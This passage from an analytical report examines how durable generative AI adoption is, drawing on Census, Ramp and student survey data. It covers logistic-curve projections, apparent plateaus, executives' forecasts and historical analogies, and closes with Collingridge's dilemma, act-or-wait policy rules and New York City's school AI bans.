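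*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports Census results showing that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions or spent more on fitting it into their operations. Use by individual workers had no such link once the researchers accounted for those two factors. This suggests that building AI into operations sometimes leads to job cuts, while giving it to staff does not. Few firms have built it in this way so far, and in Britain the ONS found that the most common ways to adopt AI were free tools and software bought from outside.

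A firm that has built software around one company's generative AI model can often switch to another supplier's model with some testing and rewriting. Making the software work without any such model would be much harder.

**Bundling** can keep AI features in use even if nobody would pay for them separately, because a firm may be unable to cancel the ones in its word processor or accounting package without giving up the whole product. Usage-based billing may be weakening this tie, since a bill that rises with use gives the customer a reason to ask whether the use is worthwhile. TechInformed reports that products billed by usage made up 36% of spending on AI inside other software, up from 24% a year earlier.

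Universities have changed their assessments in opposite ways. Some now set work that requires AI, which makes the course depend on it. Others have gone back to exams that exclude AI, which would work just as well if every chatbot closed. The 65% of British students who told Stephenson and Armstrong that their assessment had changed a lot, up from 56% in 2025, include students at both kinds of university, so the figure measures how much universities have reacted to AI, not how much they need it. The share of students whose institution provides AI tools, which rose from 9% in 2024 to 38%, is a better sign of commitment, though a university can let a licence lapse.

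People may depend on AI longest for skills they never learned themselves. A graduate who has always used AI to structure essays would find it harder to give up than a lecturer who learned to write without it. Some students already worry about this. One told the pollsters, "I'm not using my brain at all," but comments like that don't show how common the problem is.

In one experiment described in the same report, medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Those who had AI support but no feedback from lecturers scored lowest and were the most confident. Students who had both did best. The result suggests that relying on AI alone can hold back learning, but the researchers would have to test the students again without the tool to find out how dependent they had become. Dependence of this kind would also be a poor reason to call the technology a success, since people would need it partly because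 they had used it.

### If prices rose or a provider failed

The average price that American firms paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). The price had fallen another 21% in a month by Kharazian's November update.

Part of such a drop can come from customers choosing cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to 45% in September. In October they accounted for 69.5% of spending. If their share of tokens was still about 45%, their tokens cost roughly 2.8 times as much as those from standard models. The shift from 53% to 45% would then lower the average price by about 7% even if no supplier changed its prices. Since OpenAI and Anthropic also announced price cuts, most of the 41% drop probably came from AI getting cheaper rather than from customers switching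 models.

Low prices help users but may hurt the AI companies they rely on. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers, and many of that 1% are start-ups in the same few industries, funded by the same kind of investors. Businesses' spending on tokens grew by only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October, or about 28% and 6% a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the leading AI companies' spending on computing power has risen steeply. If their revenue falls short, these companies will have to raise prices, restrict free access or find more money from investors.

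Most firms could afford a higher price. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee a month. If the price doubled, AI would cover its cost by saving an employee who costs $40 an hour about 50 minutes a month. Firms in the top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee a month, and twice that is more than most engineers earn. A price rise would therefore reduce heavy use much more than it would reduce the adoption rate. If one of a supplier's 100 customers provided 80% of its revenue and then halved its use, the supplier would lose 40% of its revenue, but all 100 firms would still count as users.

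Recent cutbacks follow this pattern. Spending per employee among the top 1% fell by 9.7% in August, and Kharazian told Fortune (2026) that the figures were a "crack in the AI thesis". He pointed out that many engineers take holidays in August, and by October the same measure had reached a new high. Meanwhile, some firms had made cheaper models the default for all staff. VentureBeat reported that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, as the share of its engineers using AI coding tools rose from 32% to 84%. A company with a budget like that has to ration use, but firms can save a great deal by switching to cheaper models before they need to stop using AI.

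People who use free tools are more exposed to new charges, because most have never had to decide what AI is worth to them. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier. If there were 160 million users, that would average about $90 a month each. But a few enthusiasts could account for much of the total, and people who value AI highly might still not pay for it. A modest charge might well drive away most casual users while preserving most of the total value.

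The failure of one provider would probably do less damage than a general price rise. Many businesses already pay two providers, and they add new ones quickly. The share paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%. The greater danger is that several providers get into financial trouble together, since they depend on similar customers and investors.

Downloadable models would limit the damage if an AI developer closed. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can keep using the model or sell access to it. The developer cannot delete those copies, though it can stop releasing new versions. Companies selling access need to charge little more than the cost of running the model, because others have already paid for the training. Their prices also limit how much the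 surviving providers could charge before customers left.

Few firms use this fallback now. Ramp found that 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI used services that offer open models. The share using open models that way is probably lower, because the same services also sell access to closed ones. But Ramp's figure would miss firms that run downloaded models on their own machines, because they pay no AI supplier. In a crisis, many firms would have to learn quickly how to host a model or find someone to do it for them, so AI use would probably dip before it recovered.

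### If governments or institutions banned it

A ban would affect organisations more than individuals. Downloaded models would remain on people's computers, and a student at home could keep using one with little risk. A hospital or bank could not, because it must satisfy auditors, insurers and regulators.

Existing rules may hold down AI use in sensitive work. Bick and colleagues compared each occupation's actual use with the level predicted from how much of its work AI could do. The predicted rate for medical secretaries was 61%, but the actual rate was 16.8%. Bank tellers also fell far below their predicted rate. The researchers suggest privacy rules and the consequences of errors as reasons, though limited technical skills or weak incentives could also contribute. If rules explain much of the gap, a broad ban on workplace AI could cut use by well over half.

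The Danish survey gives some idea of what would happen if employers only withdrew their support. Where employers did not encourage chatbot use, provide a chatbot or train staff, about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work and 7% did so daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used them and 28% did so daily. Withdrawing all three might therefore cut daily use by up to three-quarters. The real drop would probably be smaller, because employers who promote chatbots may have keener staff to begin with, and workers would not forget what they had learned.

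The share of British students who said a ban or discouragement from their institution made them less likely to use AI fell from 31% in Savanta's 2025 survey to 21% in the 2026 survey. This may be because fewer students face a ban, rather than because bans have stopped working. The share who say their institution encourages AI rose from 28% to 36% over the same period.

A lasting ban would also have to cover AI built into ordinary software. An employer can quickly block a chatbot's website, but turning off every writing suggestion, search summary and automatic transcript is much harder. Some use would continue because nobody noticed it, and little of it would appear in surveys.

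### If the public turned against it

Unease about AI has so far had little effect on how many people use it. Among British students, the share who said AI's environmental impact made them less likely to use it for their studies rose from 15% to 23% in a year, while use for assessed work kept rising. In the later survey, 16% said AI had made their student experience worse. People often keep using things they disapprove of, particularly if they think stopping would put them at a disadvantage. One student complained that classmates who used AI were "scoring higher for not even doing their own work".

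Job losses from AI have barely begun, but they could test public opinion more severely. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, about 90% of firms reported no effect on employment over the past three years, but only about 60% expected none over the next three. About one in five expected AI to reduce their workforce. On average, executives expected a cut of 0.7%, while American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, so many workers will be unpleasantly surprised if the executives are right.

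Using AI can make people more worried about it. In a thread quoted by Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026), Jonathan Hartley writes that workers see a substantial risk of losing their jobs, especially when they discover for themselves that AI can do key parts of their work. Some of the people best placed to judge the technology may therefore come to oppose it while still using it.

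Hostility to AI would probably reduce its use most by leading to rules that restrict it. A worker who resents AI may still use a chatbot to meet a deadline, but a union agreement, a customer's contract or a new law can stop a whole workplace from using one. Hostility towards one AI company would matter less, because its customers could switch to another, as they would if a provider failed.

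## Projecting where use is heading

A university signing a five-year licence for a chatbot needs some idea of how common such tools will be in 2030. Forecasters usually extend past trends or ask firms about their plans. Others compare generative AI with earlier technologies that either caught on or failed to.

### Fitting a logistic curve

The standard curve for adoption is the logistic, which has the S shape that Rogers described. Its formula is

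*A*(*t*) = *K*/(1 + exp(−(*a* + *bt*))).

Here *A*(*t*) is the share of people using the technology at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *b* is the speed, and *a* sets the curve's position in time. Use reaches half the ceiling, the curve's midpoint, when *t* = −*a*/*b*. Once *K* is chosen, the formula can be rearranged as a straight line, ln(*A*/(*K* − *A*)) = *a* + *bt*, so two observations are enough to find *a* and *b*.

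In the RPS, Bick and colleagues found 31.0% of American workers using generative AI for their jobs in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Counting time in quarters from the earlier date, a projection with a ceiling of 60% takes three steps:

1. At *t* = 0, ln(31.0/29.0) = 0.067, so *a* = 0.067.
2. At *t* = 6, ln(45.2/14.8) = 1.116, so *b* = (1.116 − 0.067)/6 = 0.175.
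3. The second quarter of 2027 is *t* = 10, which gives 60/(1 + exp(−1.82)) = 51.6%.

With a ceiling of 100%, the same steps give *a* = −0.800 and *b* = 0.101.

| Use for work, % | Observed | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 37.4 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 40.5 | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| Q2 2027 | – | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| Q2 2030 | – | 58.8 | 80.6 |

Up to the spring of 2026, the curves with ceilings of 60% and 100% both fit every quarter to within 1.3 points, which is less than the survey's margin of error. Yet by 2030 they are 22 points apart. They also give different dates for the midpoint of adoption, which falls in the autumn of 2024 with the 60% ceiling and at the end of 2026 with the 100% ceiling.

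Early data barely narrow the range of possible ceilings because the growth rate is *bA*(1 − *A*/*K*). The ceiling, *K*, appears only in the last factor, which stays close to 1 while few people use the technology. Even when adoption is above 30%, the ceiling makes little difference to growth. Between late 2024 and spring 2026, growth should have slowed from 2.6 to 2.0 points a quarter under the lower ceiling and risen from 2.2 to 2.5 under the higher one. A survey with a margin of error of about two points on each quarterly change cannot detect a difference of half a point.

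Harvard University's tracker recorded 40.5% in August 2026, about seven points below both curves. Fitting the straight line to all eight quarters, including August, gives 49–51% for spring 2027 and 57–73% for spring 2030. If August was right and the spring figure was too high, curves drawn from late 2024 through August give 44–45% and 54–62% for the same dates. A reasonable range for spring 2027 is therefore about 44–55%, before allowing for survey error.

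The starting point matters almost as much. The fourth quarter of 2024 had the lowest rate in the series, so starting there makes growth look fast. Starting one quarter earlier, at 33.3%, lowers the 2030 projection under the 100% ceiling from 81% to 72%. A forecaster can check for this by refitting the curve without its first or last observation. If the projection changes by eight or ten points, the data do not support a single long-range figure.

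Even the full range of projections leaves out a decline in use, because a logistic curve fitted to growing use can slow down but never fall. The curve also treats the ceiling as fixed, but the ceiling depends on how many people start and stop using generative AI, and better models, higher prices or new rules could change those numbers.

### Two plateaus in Ramp's index

Observers can also mistake a pause in growth for a limit. Ramp's index measures the share of American businesses on its platform that pay for AI in a given month. *Corporate AI adoption may be leveling off, according to Ramp data* (2025) reported that this share had "leveled off at 41% in May" after almost ten months of growth. Mousicos (2025), in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off*, drew the same conclusion. In June, the share fell from 42.5% to 42%, its first recorded decline, according to The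 Information.

June's fall was brief and partly a measurement artefact. Kharazian (2025), in *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*, put July's rate at 43.3% and explained that Ramp had improved the model it uses to recognise AI payments, which reduced the estimated fall in June.

Ramp reported another plateau in business AI adoption a month after reporting that growth had picked up. Its *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), published on 19 November, gave a rate of 44.8% for October. Its next release, *Business AI adoption flatlines*, gave 45% for November, and The Stack covered the release in *AI adoption is now flat across US businesses, index finds*. The investment firm Apollo had already charted both Ramp's index and the Census Bureau's survey in *AI adoption rates starting to flatten out across all firm sizes* (2025).

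Growth then resumed. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* put the adoption rate at 46.6%, and its *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) put it at 50.4% for March 2026. TechInformed reported 56% for July, and Kharazian reported 56.8% for October.

Flat months are normal in a growing series, so a single one doesn't establish a plateau. Between May 2025 and October 2026, the index rose by an average of 0.9 points a month. If the underlying growth were perfectly steady, and measurement error and chance varied each month's change with a standard deviation of one point, about three of those 17 months would still show no growth.

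Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes most of the noise and any seasonal pattern. By that measure, adoption grew 15 percentage points in the year to March 2026 and, according to Ramp, 12.1 points in the year to September. Growth may well be slowing, but it has not stopped. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* overstated the pace in mid-2026 when it described the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". At 12 points a year, the index would not reach 100% until 2030, even if growth never slowed.

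Ramp also changed its method in that release, so the new figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) put overall adoption in April at 50.6% of businesses and OpenAI's share at 32.3%. Ramp's new figure for OpenAI was 39.5%, which it described as flat, so the new method must have added about seven points to OpenAI's share. It probably raised the overall rate too. The index gained about five points between April and July, but only 0.7 in September and 1.0 in October. At that monthly rate, it would have gained two or three points in three months, so the new method may account for roughly half of the five-point gain. Use in October was still far above the 45% of the supposed flatline.

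Ramp's index covers its own customers, which are not typical American firms. In September 2026, 80% of those in the information sector paid for AI, compared with 33% in accommodation and food services. Even that 33% is higher than the Census Bureau's rate of about 25% for all employers, so correcting for Ramp's mix of industries could not close the gap between Ramp's figures and the Census Bureau's. Ramp's customers must also differ from other firms in the same industry, unless the Census survey misses a great deal of use.

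The sample has also changed. Ramp had more than 30,000 corporate card customers in mid-2025, and its index now covers more than 85,000 firms, so most of them are probably new to it. The index overstates growth if the newcomers are keener on AI than the older customers, and understates it if they are less keen. Tracking a fixed set of firms would show whether either is happening. The index also leaves out free tools and, as FRED Blog points out, AI features inside other software, but Benaich notes that a firm can pay for a subscription its staff rarely use.

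Kharazian thought the boom could resume after November's figure. He argued that the rapid growth of early 2025 had coincided with a large improvement in the models, whose effect had since faded. Growth would pick up again if the models improved further or if other firms copied early adopters' best uses, and he thought both were likely.

He was right that growth would return, but new models don't reliably produce it. Anthropic's share of businesses jumped from 24.4% to 30.6% in March 2026. But Fable 5, which Anthropic released that summer and Ramp called the best model on the market, made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* attributes this to the price, which was twice that of OpenAI's flagship. Google gained customers quickly after releasing Gemini 3 in late 2025, while the overall index stayed flat. Anyone can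 attribute a rise to a recent release and a pause to the lack of one, so the theory is useful for forecasting only if the forecaster names the release and its expected effect beforehand.

### The dip among large firms

In the summer of 2025, the Census Bureau's survey seemed to show big companies giving up AI. Voronoi, a data chart site, reported that use among firms with more than 250 employees had dropped to 9% in mid-August, and suggested that they "might be starting to touch the brakes". Tech.co's *US Census Bureau* found smaller declines among medium-sized firms. Futurism's *Enterprise, Disengage* counted the drop and the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 as part of "a pretty disappointing summer for AI overall".

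Few large firms answer each survey. If they sent 2% of about 20,000 replies, as they did later that year, a single estimate for large firms is based on about 400 of them and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the true rate were 12%, the survey could easily show 9%.

Small groups also mislead when people pick out the most striking one. The city that tops a list of 25 probably had a sample that overstated its use, so its next figure will tend to be lower even if nothing has changed there. Allwork.Space's *AI Use Is Surging At Big Companies While Smaller Businesses Hold Back* (2026) relays an analysis by the office company WeWork, whose national rates match the Census figures. Phoenix had the highest rate of any major metropolitan area in January 2026, at 30.1%, but only 21.5% by July. If each figure came from 300 replies, that 8.6-point fall would exceed the seven-point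 margin of error, but some of it may still come from singling out the top city.

Averaging several surveys reduces noise. Apollo averages six, which suits the Census Bureau's survey because the bureau questions six panels of firms in turn, so each average includes every panel once. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) averages four, so differences between panels can still shift its average. It also keeps the results from the old question as a separate series.

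Smoothing can also mislead. One reading five points below the others lowers a six-survey average by 0.8 points and stays in the average for 12 weeks. Because consecutive averages share five of their six readings, several falls in a row may reflect only one or two bad surveys, even though they look like repeated confirmation on a chart. Comparing averages that don't overlap is fairer. For large firms, each average would include about 2,400 replies, and the margin of error on the change between them would be almost two points.

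August holidays may have contributed to the 2025 decline, since the survey asks about the last two weeks and a firm with half its staff away has less AI use to report. Ramp's data also show lower AI spending in August, and again in November and December. But the Census rate rose throughout the summer of 2026, so a regular seasonal dip cannot be the main explanation.

The fall extended beyond large firms. The national rate dropped from 9.3% to 8.4% between June and July 2025, slightly more than chance would usually produce with so many replies. Some firms may really have paused, but if so, only briefly, because the national rate had reached 10% by the second October survey, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. Allen found that workers' use of generative AI in the RPS grew fastest in the last quarter of 2025, just after the supposed peak.

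The Census Bureau changed its survey question in November, so nobody can tell exactly when large firms' rate of AI use recovered. That rate has climbed steeply under the new wording.

### Forecasts that have come due

Yotzov and colleagues doubt that anyone can project AI use or its effects by extending past figures. The process behind the figures keeps changing, so a 2025 estimate of how fast AI use will grow and where it will level off may not apply in 2027. Historical analogies are also risky if AI changes work in ways that no earlier technology did. And nobody, including technologists and AI companies, knows enough about every part of the economy to predict what will happen in all of them.

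One way to project AI use is to ask senior executives about their own firms and average the answers. Executives know things about their firms that no central forecaster does. Averaging reduces errors that differ from firm to firm, but not errors that every firm shares, such as failing to foresee a much better or much more expensive model.

The Census survey asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which lets us test this approach. The table compares their expectations with actual use.

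| When firms answered | Use then, % | Expected, % | Due | Result, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.4 | 6.6 | Early autumn 2024 | About 6 |
| October 2025 | 10 | 14 | April 2026 | Unknown, question changed |
| November 2025 – January 2026 | 18 | 22 | May – July 2026 | 19.5–21.8 |
| January 2026 | 17.7 | 22.4 | July 2026 | 21.7 |
| July 2026 | 21.7 | 24.5 | January 2027 | 24.6 by early October |

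The 2024 result is the 10% recorded in October 2025 minus the four-point rise over the preceding year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms expected 22% use by mid-2026, which was slightly too high. Use rose from below 20% at the start of the period to just under 22% at the end. The January forecast was within 0.7 points of the actual figure, and firms achieved 85% of the rise they had expected. However, the forecast is not independent evidence because it covers some of the same replies.

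Firms overestimated growth in the first half of the year. By July they were more cautious, expecting a rise of only 2.8 points over the next six months. Use passed the level they expected in about ten weeks, before the Census Bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its question.

A forecast should also beat simple alternatives. Assuming no change from January 2026 would have missed July's rate by four points, a much larger error than the firms made. In 2024, assuming no change would have missed by about 0.6 points, the same error as the firms'. Extending the previous five months' growth would have given roughly 7.4%, an error more than twice as large. The firms' plans are therefore a useful guide over six months, though this conclusion rests on only three usable results.

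A forecast of total adoption can also be accurate even when many firms' individual forecasts are wrong. If 40 firms in 1,000 plan to start using AI and don't, while 40 others start without having planned to, the national forecast is exactly right even though 80 firms' forecasts were wrong. In the British surveys described earlier, at least twice as many businesses took up AI as had planned to, which shows how large such errors can be.

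Expectations look less reliable over three years. In the winter of 2025–26, 69% of the firms Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in four countries used AI, and 75% expected to be using it within three years. In Britain, use had risen from 61% to 71% in about nine months. An increase of six points in three years would be a sharp slowdown. Executives may have predicted so little growth because they found it hard to imagine uses they had not yet seen.

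Yotzov and colleagues defend their respondents' forecasts with evidence that executives predict their own sales and employment accurately, but that evidence is mixed. In one set of results, when one executive expected sales to grow ten percentage points faster than another did, the actual difference averaged about five points, so the forecasts contained real information but exaggerated the differences between firms. Executives also forecast sales every year and soon learn how they did, while few have ever had to predict how a new technology will spread through their company.

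### Executives who expect less generative AI

The survey mentioned at the start, which polled executives in seven countries from May to July 2026, found that firms in most of those countries expected to use generative AI less and other kinds of AI more in three years' time. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the largest expected increases were for data processing with machine learning and for robotics and autonomous vehicles. A net 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some.

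Taken literally, the answers mean many firms plan to drop the most popular form of AI. Disappointing results could be a reason, since about nine in ten executives in the winter survey had seen no effect on productivity. But payments do not yet show a retreat, since Ramp's index was still rising in October. The same executives also expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, though they might expect those gains to come from other kinds of AI.

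Executives may also have classified future uses of generative AI under a different category. The winter questionnaire listed "text generation using large language models" and "data processing using machine learning" separately. Suppose a firm's staff now draft emails with a chatbot, and in three years the firm will have a language model read its invoices. An executive could reasonably tick text generation for today and data processing for the future, so reported use of generative AI would fall while actual use grew. Text generation was the most common technology in the winter survey, at 41% of firms, but executives already expected data processing to overtake it.

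Third, some executives may have misread the question about the future as asking only about new technologies and left out those they already had. In an invented group of 100 firms, 60 use text generation and 10 use robotics. For each technology, 15% of current users make this mistake and 10% of non-users plan to start.

- For text generation, 51 users tick the box again and 4 non-users plan to start, so expected use falls from 60% to 55%.
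- For robotics, 8.5 users tick it again on average and 9 non-users plan to start, so expected use rises from 10% to 17.5%.

No firm in the example plans to stop using any technology. The mistake lowers the forecast most for common technologies, because they have the most users to leave out. The real answers follow the same pattern, with expected use falling for the most common technology and rising for rarer ones. American firms, which reported the highest use, were among those expecting the largest declines, and respondents expected the gaps between countries to narrow.

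That pattern does not prove that anyone misread the question, because countries could also converge if every firm in the leading countries that was willing to adopt the technology had already done so. But that would explain a plateau better than a fall. Reclassification and misreading together still seem likelier than a planned cut in use, since the same executives expected AI use as a whole to increase.

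To find out whether American, British and German firms really intend to cut back on generative AI by 2029, the researchers could count the current users that expect to stop and ask those firms whether they meant it. The surveys, which the team plans to repeat twice a year, may provide an answer sooner, because if the firms do intend to cut back, their use should start falling well before 2029.

### Past technologies as a guide

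People who expect generative AI to last often compare it with the personal computer or the internet, which both looked doubtful at times. Texas Instruments left the home computer market in 1983, and IBM dropped its PCjr, a cheaper machine for families, in 1985. The dot-com crash that began in 2000 destroyed hundreds of internet companies. Americans still kept buying computers and going online, so failed products and a collapse in share prices are poor signs that people are abandoning a technology.

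Sceptics have examples too, and some of the best come from education. Massive open online courses (MOOCs) are open to anyone and were originally free. The New York Times called 2012 the year of the MOOC, and some enthusiasts predicted that MOOCs would replace most universities. In 2019, Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that, over six years of courses from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most learners never returned after their first year and completion rates had not improved. MOOCs did not replace universities, but they survived, mainly by selling professional training and online degrees.

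In the 1960s, American Samoa made televised lessons the core of its school system. The education historian Larry Cuban describes in *Teachers and Machines* (1986) how teachers and older pupils grew dissatisfied and television became a supplement to ordinary lessons. The case weakens the argument that a technology becomes permanent once schools reorganise around it. The schools still had teachers in the classroom, who could take over the lessons again.

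Like a MOOC, generative AI lets people start for free. But most American users of generative AI use it every week, whereas most MOOC learners did not come back. Officials chose classroom television for teachers, while many pupils and workers started using chatbots without waiting for permission. A chatbot that an employer buys and requires staff to use is more like classroom television in this respect.

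Choosing examples by how they turned out, as with electricity, biases the comparison. Suppose 20 technologies spread quickly, of which 12 lasted and 8 faded. If people remember 11 of the successes but only 2 of the failures, they will believe that 85% of such technologies last (11/13), when the true share is 60%. Sceptics who collect only failures will underestimate the share.

A better method is to fix the rule for choosing examples before looking at what became of them, but a strict rule leaves almost nothing to compare. A rule that admits only technologies that reached 40% of American workers within four years of their first mass-market product excludes the PC, which took about ten years to reach a similar level. A looser rule might admit every free digital service that gained tens of millions of users within two years, including many social networks and mobile games that later lost most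 of their users. Most of those were single products, however, and people who left one social network often joined another, so the decline of these products is weak evidence that people will give up a whole kind of software.

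## Deciding when policy should act

Governments, schools and universities have to make decisions about generative AI before anyone can say how many people will use it in 2030. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". People know too little about a new technology's harms to justify changing its course, and by the time they know enough, changing it has become slow and expensive.

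*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing those things too. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) applies the dilemma to chatbots, whose unusually fast spread leaves less time between the first signs of a problem and the point where it is hard to reverse.

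### Replies to Collingridge

Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since people will make mistakes about new technologies. A decision is easy to correct if people would find a mistake quickly and could undo it at little cost. He also advised keeping several options open and choosing those with low fixed costs. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that the many writers who cite the dilemma rarely engage with the rest of his argument.

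Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. If prediction were impossible, there would be no reason to prefer the flexible path to any other. He thinks most technologies fall somewhere between being unpredictable and being understood too late to act, so decision-makers should keep some options they can correct later and work out how far ahead they can see. For generative AI, they can predict only a short way ahead. American firms predicted their AI use six months ahead to within about a percentage point, while curves that fit the same data equally well differ by more than 20 points for 2030.

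History also counts against the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma. Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up, and that flying has become extremely safe. Control worked best where people already understood what caused the harm, or where a few competent organisations ran the whole system. It has been harder where the harm depends on how people choose to use a versatile tool, or where one name covers many different things, as Parson says "artificial intelligence" does.

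This suggests splitting AI policy into smaller decisions. Universities have long dealt with ghost-written essays and know how to respond to them, even if chatbots have made them cheaper. Nobody has yet seen what happens to children who learn to write with a chatbot's help, so deciding whether to allow that needs more caution.

### A rule for acting or waiting

Suppose a measure, such as a retraining programme for teachers or a new examination system, has an unrecoverable cost *C* and yields a benefit *B* in every year that use of generative AI lasts. Use is certain to last the first year. After that, it either continues, with probability *p*, or stops for good, and policymakers who wait a year will learn which.

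If use continues, the measure will be in force from the second year whether the government acts now or waits. Acting now therefore makes only two differences. It gains *B* in the first year, and it wastes *C* if use then stops, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. Acting now is better when

*B* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

With *C* = 10 and *B* = 2, the government should act now only if *p* is above 0.8. With *C* = 2, it should act now whatever *p* is, because the first year's benefit covers the cost.

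A measure can be worth taking now but worth more if postponed. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and use, if it continues, lasts ten more years. In the expensive case, acting now is worth 4 on average (−10 + 2 + 0.6 × 20). Waiting is worth 6 (0.6 × (20 − 10)), because the government pays only if use continues.

The rule assumes that use either continues in full or stops completely, that future benefits count as much as present ones, and that a year's delay changes neither the cost nor the benefit. It also assumes that the measure is worth its cost if use lasts, which in the expensive case requires more than five further years of use.

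The most doubtful assumption is that waiting gives a clear answer. If next year's surveys had only an 80% chance of indicating the right decision, the government would sometimes pay for a measure nobody needed and sometimes miss one that was needed. Waiting would then be worth 4, no more than acting at once. Waiting is worthwhile only if somebody measures use well in the meantime.

### Harm during the wait, and measures that can be undone

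The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from *C* = 10 and *B* = 2.

| Change to the example | Act now if | Lowest *p* for acting now |
|---|---|---|
| None | *B* > (1 − *p*)*C* | 0.80 |
| Waiting does lasting harm worth 3 | *B* + 3 > (1 − *p*)*C* | 0.50 |
| Delay raises the cost from 10 to 15 | *B* + 5*p* > (1 − *p*)*C* | 0.53 |
| Half the cost is recoverable if use stops | *B* > (1 − *p*)*C*/2 | 0.60 |
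| Delay lowers the cost from 10 to 6 | *B* − 4*p* > (1 − *p*)*C* | Never |

The second and third rows give reasons to act quickly. A child goes through eighth grade only once, so a government that finds the right policy two years later can't make up for that year. The third row is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, since the measure costs more as people come to depend on what it restricts. In the last row, waiting is better even if use is certain to last, because the saving is greater than the benefit lost in a year.

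Environmental economists have worked on this trade-off for longer. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) weighs the unrecoverable cost of a regulation against the irreversible damage that the regulation would have prevented. In the climate models of *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is worth more when learning is slow and a tipping point may be close.

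Acting early can also mean adopting AI early, which may do lasting harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that doesn't know whether a new technology will prove harmful and may be unable to abandon it if it does. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as time passes without bad news. For example, they think chatbots in secondary schools may be impossible to remove even after they have clearly harmed learning. Faster technical progress can strengthen the case for going slowly, because in their model a more capable technology also does more damage if it proves harmful.

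Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and gets nearly the opposite advice. In his model, people discover harms only by using the technology, so delay teaches them nothing. Take a benefit of 1 a year, a possible harm of 3 a year, and a second year that counts for 90% of the first. If *m* is the chance that the harm is real, a planner who learned nothing from use would adopt only when *m* was below 33%. If the planner can learn from the first year and then stop, full adoption is worth 1 − 3*m* + 0.9(1 − *m*), which is positive up to 49%. If adoption can't be reversed, immediate full adoption is best only below 21%. (The draft of January 2024 prints the condition for the reversible case with a minus sign where its own payoff formula gives a plus. These figures follow the payoff formula.)

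The two models differ on whether finding out about harms requires wide use, and the answer probably depends on the harm. A trial in a few hundred classrooms could show whether pupils learn less algebra with a chatbot, without exposing every pupil in the country, but it could not show what happens to the value of a school certificate once every pupil has a chatbot.

### New York's two bans

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, according to District Administration. Education Week (2023) reported that officials were worried about cheating and put the site on a restricted list that also included Netflix and YouTube. By February, officials were looking for a way to allow it again, according to City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023). On 18 May, the schools chancellor, David Banks, ended the ban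 in an essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, where he promised that the schools would now "embrace its potential".

By the rule above, the block was reasonable to try, although people often describe it as an embarrassing U-turn. Adding a website to a list takes almost no effort or money, and removing it takes no more. The benefit was small, since pupils could still open ChatGPT at home or on their own phones. The city also missed a chance to learn from the block. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) reported that the city did not announce an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach until October 2023. By then, the block had been gone for more than four months.

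The city has since restricted AI again. On 2 September 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI use by pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026), or two-thirds of all pupils, according to Gould's *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (2026). High schools may still use AI in limited ways, for subjects such as AI literacy, and pupils with disabilities keep their assistive technology. Teachers may not use AI for grading. Days before term, Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) found that schools still didn't know which tools the moratorium covered.

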